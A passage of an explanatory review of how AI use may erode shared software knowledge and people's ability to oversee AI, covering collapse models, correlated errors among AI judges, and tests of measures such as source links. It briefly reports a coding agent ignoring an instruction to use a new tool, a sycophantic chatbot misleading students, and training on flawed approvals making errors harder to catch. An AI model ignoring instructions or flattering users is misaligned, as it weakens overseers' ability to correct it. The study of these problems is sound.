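N is the number of people who pool their knowledge, λ₂ is how much each unit of effort adds, and D is how much the world changes. As in the simple stock example, people have to keep contributing to replace what goes out of date. But better AI advice now reduces their effort, because they gain less from finding out for themselves what the AI has already told them. The shared pool of knowledge then shrinks, which makes effort even less rewarding.

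People can end up worse off even though each of them uses AI sensibly. Suppose a developer succeeds only by getting both the general principle and the details of their own program right. Without AI, the chances are 90% and 60%, so the developer succeeds 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). AI raises the second chance to 95%, and success rises to about 86%. If the decline in shared knowledge later reduces the first chance to 50%, success falls to about 48%. (These figures are invented too, and leave out the effort saved.)

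Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a technical condition on prior knowledge, that long-run welfare is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy. Once the advice is good, further improvements add little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage.

### When general knowledge collapses

Whether general knowledge can disappear depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people change their effort when the reward for a little more effort changes by 1%. In the theory, this elasticity equals 1/(α − 1). If it is below 4, the pool of general knowledge always settles above zero, although better AI makes it smaller. If it is above 4, the pool shrinks towards nothing once it falls below a certain level. If the elasticity is above 4 and AI accuracy passes a threshold, the pool collapses whatever its starting size.

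The number 4 comes from the case where the pool is already very small. Halving the pool then cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people only halve their effort, so the pool recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and the pool keeps shrinking.

An elasticity of 4 is high. It means people would cut their effort by about 34% if the reward for it fell by 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real elasticity, so they show that a collapse is possible but not that it is likely.

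The result also assumes that AI supplies only context-specific knowledge. This assumption fits a coding agent that repairs a program without the developer learning why it was broken, but it fits less well for a chatbot that explains `sort`, because the explanation is general knowledge. The equations also treat the AI's accuracy as fixed, so as the pool of public knowledge shrinks, people become less able to make good use of the AI's advice, but the advice itself does not get worse.

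### Copying knowledge that goes out of date

Another theory, about the accuracy of the AI's answers, builds on a paradox that Alan Rogers described in 1988. People can find something out for themselves or copy someone else, which takes less effort. Copying works well while most people still find things out for themselves, but as it spreads, more people copy from other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date. Copying stops spreading once it works no better than finding things out, and by then people are no better off than if nobody had copied. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, found the same result in simulations where people could also learn from an AI system.

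Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, adds that the next AI model learns from what people write, including what they copied from the last one. Suppose a right answer is worth 1. People who find it out themselves pay a cost c and are always right, so they gain 1 − c. People who ask the AI pay nothing and are right with probability a, its accuracy. From one model release to the next, accuracy changes like this:

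a(next) = (1 − u) × [f + (1 − f) × k × a]

Here u is the share of facts that change between releases, f is the share of training text from people who found things out themselves, and k is the chance that a fact survives copying.

If the effort of finding an answer without the AI is set at 0.3, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%. If accuracy were 80%, more people would ask the AI, so less fresh knowledge would reach the next model and accuracy would fall. People would go back to finding things out themselves if it were 60%. If 5% of facts change between releases and copying is otherwise perfect, 12% of the training text has to be fresh to keep accuracy at 70%.

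This outcome is less bleak if finding out is harder for some people than for others. When Le spread the effort of finding out evenly across people, from 0 to 0.6, and had AI write 30% of the training text directly, accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. The gains went to the people for whom finding out was hardest. Payoffs also stayed well above the level without AI if people could check answers with little effort and correct the wrong ones. Le derived these results from equations and simulations and has not tested them on real users.

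Le did test the copying part on a language model. The experiment used OPT-125m, a small and now very old model from Meta, and 2,000 fictional people who each lived in one of 50 cities. Some of these people moved between generations of the model. Each new generation started with the previous one's weights (its adjustable numbers) and trained on a mix of fresh, correct text and text the previous generation had written.

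| People who moved between generations | Fresh text | Right answers | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% | 0% |
| None | 50% | 81% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 68% | 7% |
| 40% | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 46% | 19% |

Fresh text made the models far more accurate but hardly reduced the share of answers that were outdated. When 40% of people moved each time, outdated answers rose from about 22% of all errors with 10% fresh text to 35% with 50% fresh text. In another version, where each generation started again from the original OPT-125m, the models gave fewer outdated answers but also fewer correct ones.

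Outdated answers may be especially hard for developers to catch. Someone who checks an answer against an old tutorial may find the same advice there, as with the package that used to be called `haystack`.

### How model collapse differs

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier ones. It can happen even if nothing in the world changes. Rare content disappears first, partly by chance. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions an obscure setting, a model that generates 10,000 sentences with the same frequencies will leave the setting out about 37% of the time. A later model trained only on those sentences then can't learn about the setting.

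Keeping the original text largely solves this problem. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it to train each generation of models, performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when the researchers replaced the earlier text with each generation's output, but not when they added the output to the earlier text.

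Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. They argue that many predictions of catastrophe unrealistically assume that companies throw away their old data, but they consider the loss of rare content a real threat. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions. It also gives artificial examples in which those assumptions fail and models collapse quickly even though the old data is kept.

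The old Stack Overflow archive can therefore help models retain information about how software used to work, but it doesn't cover what has changed since. It may even make outdated answers persist longer. Le simulated a model that repeats the majority claim about a fact in its training text. It needed 32% fresh text to stay at 70% accuracy, up from 12%, because new statements had to outnumber the old ones.

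Companies can also filter AI-written text before training on it, but selecting text because it looks plausible makes the loss of rare words worse. In one of Le's experiments, OPT-125m produced twice as much text as was needed to train the next generation. When Le kept a random half each time, 57% of rare words survived ten generations. When Le kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% did. A filter that checks claims against the world, for example by running code on the current version of a library, should do better because it brings in new information, though Le has not yet tested one.

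If AI gets worse as more people use it, the harm can outweigh the benefit. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes people who work in pairs and share the result. In one example, where AI quality falls steeply with use, half the people end up using AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. AI users save effort but contribute worse work to their partners. However, the theory assumes the decline in quality, and keeping old data or adding fresh data could make it much smaller.

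### Where else AI companies can get knowledge

AI companies could replace some of the missing public answers with other sources. Documentation and source code can describe new features before anyone has asked about them, and a coding agent can run `scores.sort()` on 9 and 80 to see what happens. But many questions arise because software behaves differently from its documentation, or because two tools don't work together. Access to a project's code also gave only a small improvement in tests by Alebachew and colleagues, though those tests used models from 2024.

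Private conversations can fill some of these gaps, because they contain real problems, error messages and attempted solutions. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24, 2026, the company would train AI models on what individual users type into its Copilot assistant and what they receive back, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise accounts are exempt. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* lets the company train on users' chats and coding sessions and keep them for five years, if the users agree.

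According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub found that users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions after it trained on data from Microsoft employees. That is encouraging, but people also accept wrong suggestions when they don't notice the errors. A company that treats acceptance as a sign of correctness would train its next model on those errors, much as RLHF can reward errors that raters miss. The company could find some of these mistakes through later errors and corrections in the same project, if it can connect those to the original suggestions.

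In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use another theoretical model to show that an AI system that combines people's beliefs can't reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly on feedback from users. In the model, systems trained on data about a particular topic do improve learning.

Private data could keep AI answers accurate without restoring public knowledge. The Decoder reports that GitHub may share Copilot data with Microsoft but not with outside AI providers. Developers who want to check an answer can't read the conversations it came from.

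### Objections to the theory of knowledge collapse

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that people who rely on AI may contribute too little to shared knowledge, but doubt that this will lead to collapse. Their most important objection is that nobody knows how much people reduce their effort. The reduction probably varies between occupations. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the original paper, says that mandatory training can keep AI from eliminating a profession's shared knowledge. Most software developers have no such requirement, though employers and curiosity give them reasons to learn.

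Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this in an extension of their model, where AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge each period. The pool of general knowledge then never falls to zero, but it still shrinks as AI advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy, so the pool could grow instead. For software, this seems plausible where a computer can test the result, but less so for judgements such as which database will suit a project in three years.

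Another objection is that the theory's two fixed kinds of knowledge leave no room for new skills that AI makes useful. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people have long feared new tools for thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, for example, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. This history is a reason for caution, but they accept that AI may be different because it can do the reasoning as well as store the result.

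They are even more sceptical of the proposal by Acemoglu and colleagues to limit the accuracy of AI advice, because no company has an incentive to make its own product worse. They prefer strengthening the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, which also helps in the original theory.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the assumption that people within a generation are identical and that generations don't overlap. In a real software team, experienced developers work alongside beginners and can pass on what they know. That could slow a collapse, at least until those developers retire.

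### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The fall in public questions fits all of these theories. It also fits the possibility that the knowledge has only moved to private chats and company records, as Kallel and El Louadi emphasise. The kinds of mistakes that people and AI systems make would be more informative:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Too few new contributions | More AI errors about new software than about older software |
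| Copied knowledge going out of date | More answers that used to be right, especially about software that changes quickly |
| Model collapse | Worse answers on rare topics, even where the software has not changed |
| Loss of people's general knowledge | People make worse decisions even when the AI's advice is accurate |
| Other data replacing public answers | AI answers about new software stay good while public contributions fall |

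Researchers could test the first three by giving the same questions to successive versions of a model and sorting the wrong answers into those that used to be right and those that never were. They would need to compare old topics with new ones, and common topics with rare ones, because general improvements in AI could hide a decline in one area. They should also run the test with and without web search, since search can make up for missing training data. So far, AI models have improved greatly while new questions on Stack Overflow have almost disappeared. This counts against a rapid decline in answer quality, but not against a slow one or one limited to new and rare topics.

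Kallel and El Louadi say the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts that AI advice will eventually get worse too. That prediction does not follow from the original equations, which treat the AI's accuracy as fixed, so continued good answers would not refute them. A better test would follow developers whose employers introduce AI at different times, and measure both what the developers contribute publicly and what they can still explain without AI. The test would measure how their effort responds to AI. It would not directly show whether the elasticity is above the theory's threshold of 4, because that elasticity describes how effort responds to its reward.

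## What this means for people's ability to check AI systems

A developer who accepts a wrong answer may also learn it, and later use it to judge other AI output. If this happens often, AI reduces people's oversight capacity, which is their ability to notice that an AI system is wrong and to correct it, given their knowledge, time and tools. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To recognise an AI error, a person needs knowledge that does not contain the same error.
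2. People increasingly get their knowledge from AI.
3. Some AI errors are plausible enough for people to learn them.
4. Some errors will therefore get through because the person checking has learned them from AI.

A shared error is a mistake that an AI system makes and that the person checking it also believes, because that person learned it from AI.

### Why a checker needs independent knowledge

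A developer who believes that JavaScript's `sort` compares numbers as numbers will approve `scores.sort()`. Reading more carefully doesn't help, because the line matches what the developer believes. Running it on 9 and 80 would expose the mistake, so a person can sometimes catch an error without already knowing the correct behavior. But the developer needs a reason to try those numbers, and many false explanations can't be run.

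A second AI system is only a partly independent check. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that act as judges of other systems' output. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of information:

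effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 10 judges and a correlation of r = 0.21, the effective number of judges is about 3.5, which matches the researchers' figure. Adding more judges helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 4.8.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often. A stronger second model should catch more errors overall, but those it misses are more likely to be errors both models make.

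### How much knowledge comes from AI

Many developers learn from AI, but very few learn only from it. In a Stack Overflow survey of about 900 developers, conducted with OpenAI and summarised by the developer news site daily.dev, 64% used AI for learning, up from 37% in 2024. The number of resources developers relied on fell sharply, but Stack Overflow reports that experienced developers still turn to technical documentation first.

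Developers who use several sources may still check each fact in only one. Someone may read the documentation for a database and ask a chatbot about `sort`, and the survey would record that they use both. Some tutorials and search results are also written by AI. The second premise is too strong if it means that AI has replaced other sources, but AI is probably the only source a developer consults for many facts.

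### Whether people learn AI's errors

The most direct evidence comes from psychology. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people did a simulated medical classification task, some of them with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. When those people continued without the AI, they made the same errors it had made.

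*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up, used a similar design. The AI gave wrong recommendations on ten tissue samples of one type, and participants later classified five more samples of that type without the AI. People who were warned that the AI could be wrong adopted less of its bias. These studies show that people can learn errors from AI, but because the tasks were short and simplified, they don't show how many errors developers learn or how long they remember them.

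Students also adopt wrong answers from AI meant to help them learn. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a participant who solved a game theory problem correctly, then changed the answer to match a wrong AI suggestion. This single case of overreliance doesn't show whether the participant kept believing the wrong answer.

The wrong answers people come to believe are mostly the ones their usual checks don't catch. A JavaScript developer who tries `scores.sorted()` gets an error message and stops trusting the command. But `scores.sort()` sorts correctly whenever all the scores have two digits, and each success makes the developer more confident in it.

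Outdated advice can be hard to catch because it often still works. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of the models' calls were deprecated, meaning that the library's maintainers advise against using them and may later remove them. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described testing whether a coding agent would use a new command-line tool for SharePoint, its document-sharing product. The agent used the old tool from memory. When the testers told it to use the new one, it treated the instruction as imprecise and still used the old one. A newcomer who learned SharePoint development from that agent would have no reason to object to the old tool in a later review.

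### How shared errors reduce detection

If an AI system makes 10 errors and a checker catches 60% of them, 4 go undetected. If the checker has learned five of those errors from AI and catches none of them, but still catches 60% of the other five, the detection rate falls to 30% and 7 errors go undetected.

More generally, if s is the share of errors that the checker has learned from AI and d is the detection rate for the rest:

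detection rate = (1 − s) × d

| Errors the checker has learned from AI | Detection rate | Missed out of 10, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 4 |
| 20% | 48% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 7 |
| 80% | 12% | 8.8 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of s. The formula also assumes that the learned errors are just as easy to catch as the others. If the five learned errors included all four that the checker would have missed anyway, only one extra error would get through, for a total of 5. If the checker would otherwise have caught all five, 9 would get through. People mostly learn errors that they are bad at catching, so the true loss is probably nearer the lower figure at first. It can grow later if a false belief keeps someone from looking up and learning the correct fact.

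A more accurate AI can make up for the loss. With detection at 30%, the AI would have to make fewer than 6 errors instead of 10 for the number missed to fall back below about 4. But a false belief can still do harm after the AI has stopped making the mistake. A newer model may write `scores.sort((a, b) => a - b)`, and a developer who learned from an older one may delete the part in brackets as unnecessary.

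### Learning about AI from AI

To oversee AI systems, people also need to know what the systems can do and when they tend to fail. In Stack Overflow's 2026 Developer Survey, 79% of those learning something new wanted AI skills, while 52% were learning new coding skills. Seventy percent of respondents ask AI when they look for answers. Many people probably learn about AI from AI, but this is an inference, since the published results don't connect the 79% and 70% figures.

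AI systems are often a poor source of information about themselves. A model's training text predates its release, so it can't include the finished model's documentation or users' experience with it. Schmid and McDonald (2026), who work with developers at Google, write in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* that "our models don't know about themselves when they're trained".

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 117 coding tasks that used the Gemini API. The model succeeded on 28.2% of the tasks on its own and on 96.6% when it had a "skill", a package of current information and sample code, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The model could clearly write the programs once it had up-to-date facts.

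The gap is narrowing. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeds on over 70% of tasks without the skill but needs it to reach 90%. Skills can also go out of date without anyone noticing.

Models are better at naming the family they belong to than their exact model name. In a test described in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. Older models without a reasoning step were easily confused about which company's model they were. The researchers reached the models through their APIs, whereas a chat product can supply the name in its hidden instructions.

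People can fairly easily check whether code fails or a model name is wrong. A model's estimate of its own abilities is harder to check and tends to be too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident when predicting whether they would succeed at a task, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

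More recent tests show the same tendency. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success before attempting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set of tasks and 15 on the harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six models tried to match three answers to their authors. Random matching gets one of the three right on average. Three of the models averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches, while their stated confidence averaged 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, so not all leading models assessed themselves poorly on this one task.

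*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closest to testing what people learn about AI from AI. In the study, 24 students debugged machine-learning models with two chatbots, one of which agreed with them much more readily. With the more agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and more often followed irrelevant or incorrect advice. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The study is small, but it suggests that learners may not be able to tell whether a chatbot is teaching them about AI well.

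### From Bainbridge to AI agents

The worry that automation weakens the people who supervise it is much older than language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the less practice its human operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must take over. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots missed automation errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed was in front of them.

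Shared errors add to this problem because someone who has learned an error from AI may feel confident in a false belief, and practice with a false rule may strengthen that belief. The operator Bainbridge describes loses skill and awareness, but may well feel unsure as a result and can restore the lost skill through practice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to follow a long, fast stream of plans, commands and results while trying to do their own work. As they approve one request after another, they pay less attention to each. The agent also does the work that would have kept their skills up.

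Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired or less skilled overseers approve work because it reads fluently, and companies use those approvals as signs of success when training the next model. The new model then produces confident summaries and simple plans that are easier to approve without thought. Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of the whole loop, but Wen and colleagues found support for one part of it in experiments where training on flawed approval made errors harder for people to catch.

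Shared errors could make the loop worse. Raters who can't tell `scores.sort()` from the correct line choose at random, so the correct line is still chosen more often overall. But if 60% of raters have learned from AI that `scores.sort()` is correct, they will choose it every time. Raters will then prefer the wrong answer in at least 60% of comparisons, and training will make it more common.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up. The objection still has some force, because Agarwal and colleagues found that a much larger share of agent-written changes on GitHub had a recorded human review by early 2026 than in mid-2025. Projects can evidently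 change their habits within months, though a recorded review may still be careless.

The amount of work to check is also growing. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports figures from a securities filing by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added that month, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. With that increase, an engineer who needed ten minutes a day to read their new code in 2024 would now need more than seven and a half hours. Most of that checking must be automatic or selective, so people's knowledge matters most when they decide what to test and which parts to read.

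### How much an overseer has to understand

Nobody can understand everything an AI system produces, so some researchers have tried to say how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee AI in a particular job. It has three parts:

- Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, beyond judging whether it sounds right.
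- Reconstruction is the ability to work out the reasoning again, under time pressure, when something goes wrong.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that information is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop.

Strength in one part of this ability can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a developer may spot that a payment program has charged someone twice but be unable to work out why. Lin and colleagues want developers to know a program's assumptions, the conditions that must always hold and the ways it can fail, but don't expect them to memorise syntax. Developers below the threshold end up handing the problem back to the AI instead of debugging it themselves.

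People should show this understanding without AI help, because an assisted explanation doesn't reveal what they could do if the AI were wrong or unavailable. But working without AI doesn't remove what someone has already learned from it. A developer could give a fluent but wrong explanation from memory of how `sort` handles numbers, and an examiner who had learned the same mistake would give full marks. A test can find shared errors only if its answer key comes from an independent source.

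Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight often fails suddenly, because AI help hides a supervisor's loss of understanding until an unusual problem requires that understanding. This is plausible, but their threshold for sufficient understanding is conceptual, not measured, and the learning experiments compared group averages, which can't show a sudden collapse. The proposal is useful even if the decline is gradual, because it implies that an organisation unable to keep a supervisor's understanding high enough should change the system, narrow the supervisor's role or give the responsibility to someone else, instead of blaming the person who approved the output.

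In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (March 2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues present a framework that looks at the whole organisation. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having someone approve each output is not enough. To monitor successfully, the overseer needs to have the relevant information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly.

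Shared errors mainly affect how people interpret what they see. Suppose a game's score page shows 5, 80, 9. The developer notices that the order is wrong, but if they believe that `sort` orders numbers by value, they may look for the fault in the code that saves the scores. A security hole may have no visible sign, and a developer with a false belief about what is safe may not look for the hole at all.

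To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is practical at that moment. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which other people look for patterns over days or weeks. Many similar complaints about score pages could reveal an error that each developer missed. Like having many people read a Stack Overflow page, this works as long as at least one person involved knows better or investigates further.

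### Tests and proofs

One reply to the shared-error argument is that people can check a result without knowing how anyone produced it. To check that two numbers are the factors of a third, you only have to multiply them. Similarly, a developer can test whether a program puts 9 before 80 even if they misunderstand how `sort` works. They need to know what the result should be, but most people know that 9 comes before 80 without asking AI. A formal proof covers every possible list, not only the ones tested.

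This is the strongest reply when people can state exactly what they want, but it is weaker when the shared error is about what they should want. None of the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment included a check that a server's certificate matched its name. A developer who has learned from AI that encryption alone makes a connection safe won't write a test for that check or put it in the specification. The program can then pass every test, or come with a valid proof, and still let an attacker pose as the server.

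A model can also write code that is correct and passes its tests but specifies a version of a software library with a known security hole. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examines which library versions models choose. A program that checks each version against a list of known holes can catch unsafe ones even when the developer believes the code is safe, but only if someone thinks to run it.

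### Experts and compilers

People have always relied on knowledge they can't check. Patients trust doctors, and programmers trust compilers to translate their code into machine code, usually without reading the result. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) gives the best argument for treating AI the same way. If a source is reliably better than you, replacing its judgement with yours makes you less accurate. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time and you are right 80%. If you override it whenever you disagree, you always end up with your own answer, so you are right only 80% of the time.

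The argument works for systems with a good record on the same kind of question. But Lange points out that AI often doesn't show the signs that help people recognise when an expert is failing, such as hesitation or a break with the field's accepted methods. He recommends deferring to the system by default, unless the question is outside the area where it has proved reliable, there is evidence of repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or you know something the system probably didn't take into account.

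Those exceptions are sensible, but using them takes independent knowledge. If you and your second source both learned from similar AI systems, the source won't contradict the mistakes you share. Human experts also share mistakes, since many attended the same schools and read the same textbooks. But a profession's many teachers make different mistakes, while a mistake in one widely used model can reach all its users.

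An experiment on judging faces offers some support for this difference. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and were slightly biased towards "sad". Interacting with AI amplified this bias, but learning from other people's judgements did not. Judging expressions is very different from programming, so the result shows only that the two kinds of learning can differ.

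Compilers are a weaker comparison. A compiler follows a published definition of a programming language and normally gives the same output for the same input, so many users can reproduce a fault and report it. An AI system's answer to an open question has no such definition to meet, may change from one attempt to the next, and often appears in a private chat. The comparison fits better when a model does a narrow job that other software checks, such as converting a file from one format to another.

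### AI as a teacher

AI can also give people knowledge that helps them check AI answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms with LearnLM, Google's AI tutor. After a mistake, 94.9% of students who chatted with a human tutor resolved their misconception, compared with 86.8% of those who got a pre-written hint. Students did about as well with LearnLM as with the human tutor. But experts supervised LearnLM's messages and could correct them before students learned from them, a safeguard developers don't have when they ask a chatbot a question.

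Unsupervised AI tutors can help too. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people resolved 64% of their errors with help from an AI tutor that asked questions to lead them towards the right answer. They improved at the skills they had practised but not at related ones. Explaining the right answer did not reliably teach people more than just showing it, even though they rated the explanations as more effective. The participants knew little about the subject beforehand, so experienced developers might learn more from explanations.

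Some of an AI teacher's errors can do more damage than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) analysed AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the AI rejected "0.30 Euro" because the expected answer was "30 cents", a mistake most students would quickly recognise. In others, it gave convincing but wrong explanations that students could absorb without noticing. The researchers did not test whether students learned these wrong explanations.

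Learning from AI makes people better at checking it only if the true things they learn help them more than the false ones harm them. If the checker who catches 60% of 10 errors learns two of those errors from AI as facts, that person must catch more than 75% of the other eight to end up better off. If the checker learns five, they will end up worse off, because catching all of the other five would give a detection rate of only 50%. Researchers could test which case is closer to reality by having some developers learn a library from AI and others from its documentation, then asking both groups to find the AI's own mistakes.

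## Which measures help people catch errors

Some measures reduce undetected errors by improving the AI's answers or by helping readers check them. Others work more slowly, by adding to what readers know or by correcting the public pages that people and AI systems learn from. Researchers have tested some of these measures, though rarely on developers at work, and others are still proposals.

| Measure | What it improves | Evidence so far |
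|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Reader's check | Experiment with 308 people |
| Pointing out contradictions | Reader's check | Indirect |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Reader's check | Experiment on choosing food |
| Running code and tests | Answer and reader's check | Tools tried on faulty programs |
| AI critics | Answer and reader's check | Experiments on short Python programs |
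| Training for checkable answers | Reader's check, at some cost to the answer | Experiment on school maths |
| Comprehension audits | Reader's knowledge | Proposal |
| Labelling AI text, publishing solved chats | Public record | Proposals |
| Repairing old answers from comments | Public record | Comparison with human edits |

### Sources and visible contradictions

Steyvers and colleagues found that matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence can help readers tell which answers to doubt. A link to a source lets readers check those answers. For example, a developer given `scores.sort()` to sort numbers can read on the linked MDN page that the method compares items as text by default, which can put numbers in the wrong order.

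Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of links on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw a prepared answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

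| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Links alone made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. They raised the share of errors people caught from about 22% to 32%, so people still missed about two-thirds of them. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of this benefit.

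Developers may still be better off with both links and explanations. If people behaved the same way with an AI system that was right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 answers they would accept about 69 right ones and 6.8 wrong ones with links alone, compared with 74 right ones and 7.7 wrong ones if they also had explanations. Links alone are therefore the better choice only where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

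Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and relevant. An invented or irrelevant link could make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

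Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but also figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

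Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. They didn't test this, and it could backfire if readers took an answer without highlights to be correct. For example, an answer that wrongly says `sort` compares numbers, then gives code that relies on this, contains no contradiction to highlight.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another measure is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A difference between the two answers gives them a reason to look more closely.

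In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before a simulated AI system showed its suggestion, and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that showed a suggestion with an explanation right away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which would make a company reluctant to adopt them.

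People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs than people who don't. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the same experiment as evidence that people who enjoy such thinking less are more prone to overreliance, so the designs may be least effective for the people who most need them.

Before seeing an AI system's answer, developers probably benefit more from writing down the output they expect than from writing the code themselves. In JavaScript, for example, `scores.sort()` sorts numbers as text, so it puts 80 before 9. A developer who writes that line and then gets the same one from the AI will only become more confident in the mistake, but one who writes down that 9, 80 and 5 should come out as 5, 9, 80 can catch it by checking the actual output. Writing down the expected output also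 suits coding agents better, since it's impractical to draft several hundred lines just to compare them with the agent's version.

### Running code and tests

An agent can improve its answer by running the code before replying, and developers can check the answer better if they run the code themselves afterwards. Running code does not help catch a false explanation. How well it catches errors in the code depends heavily on who decides what the right result is.

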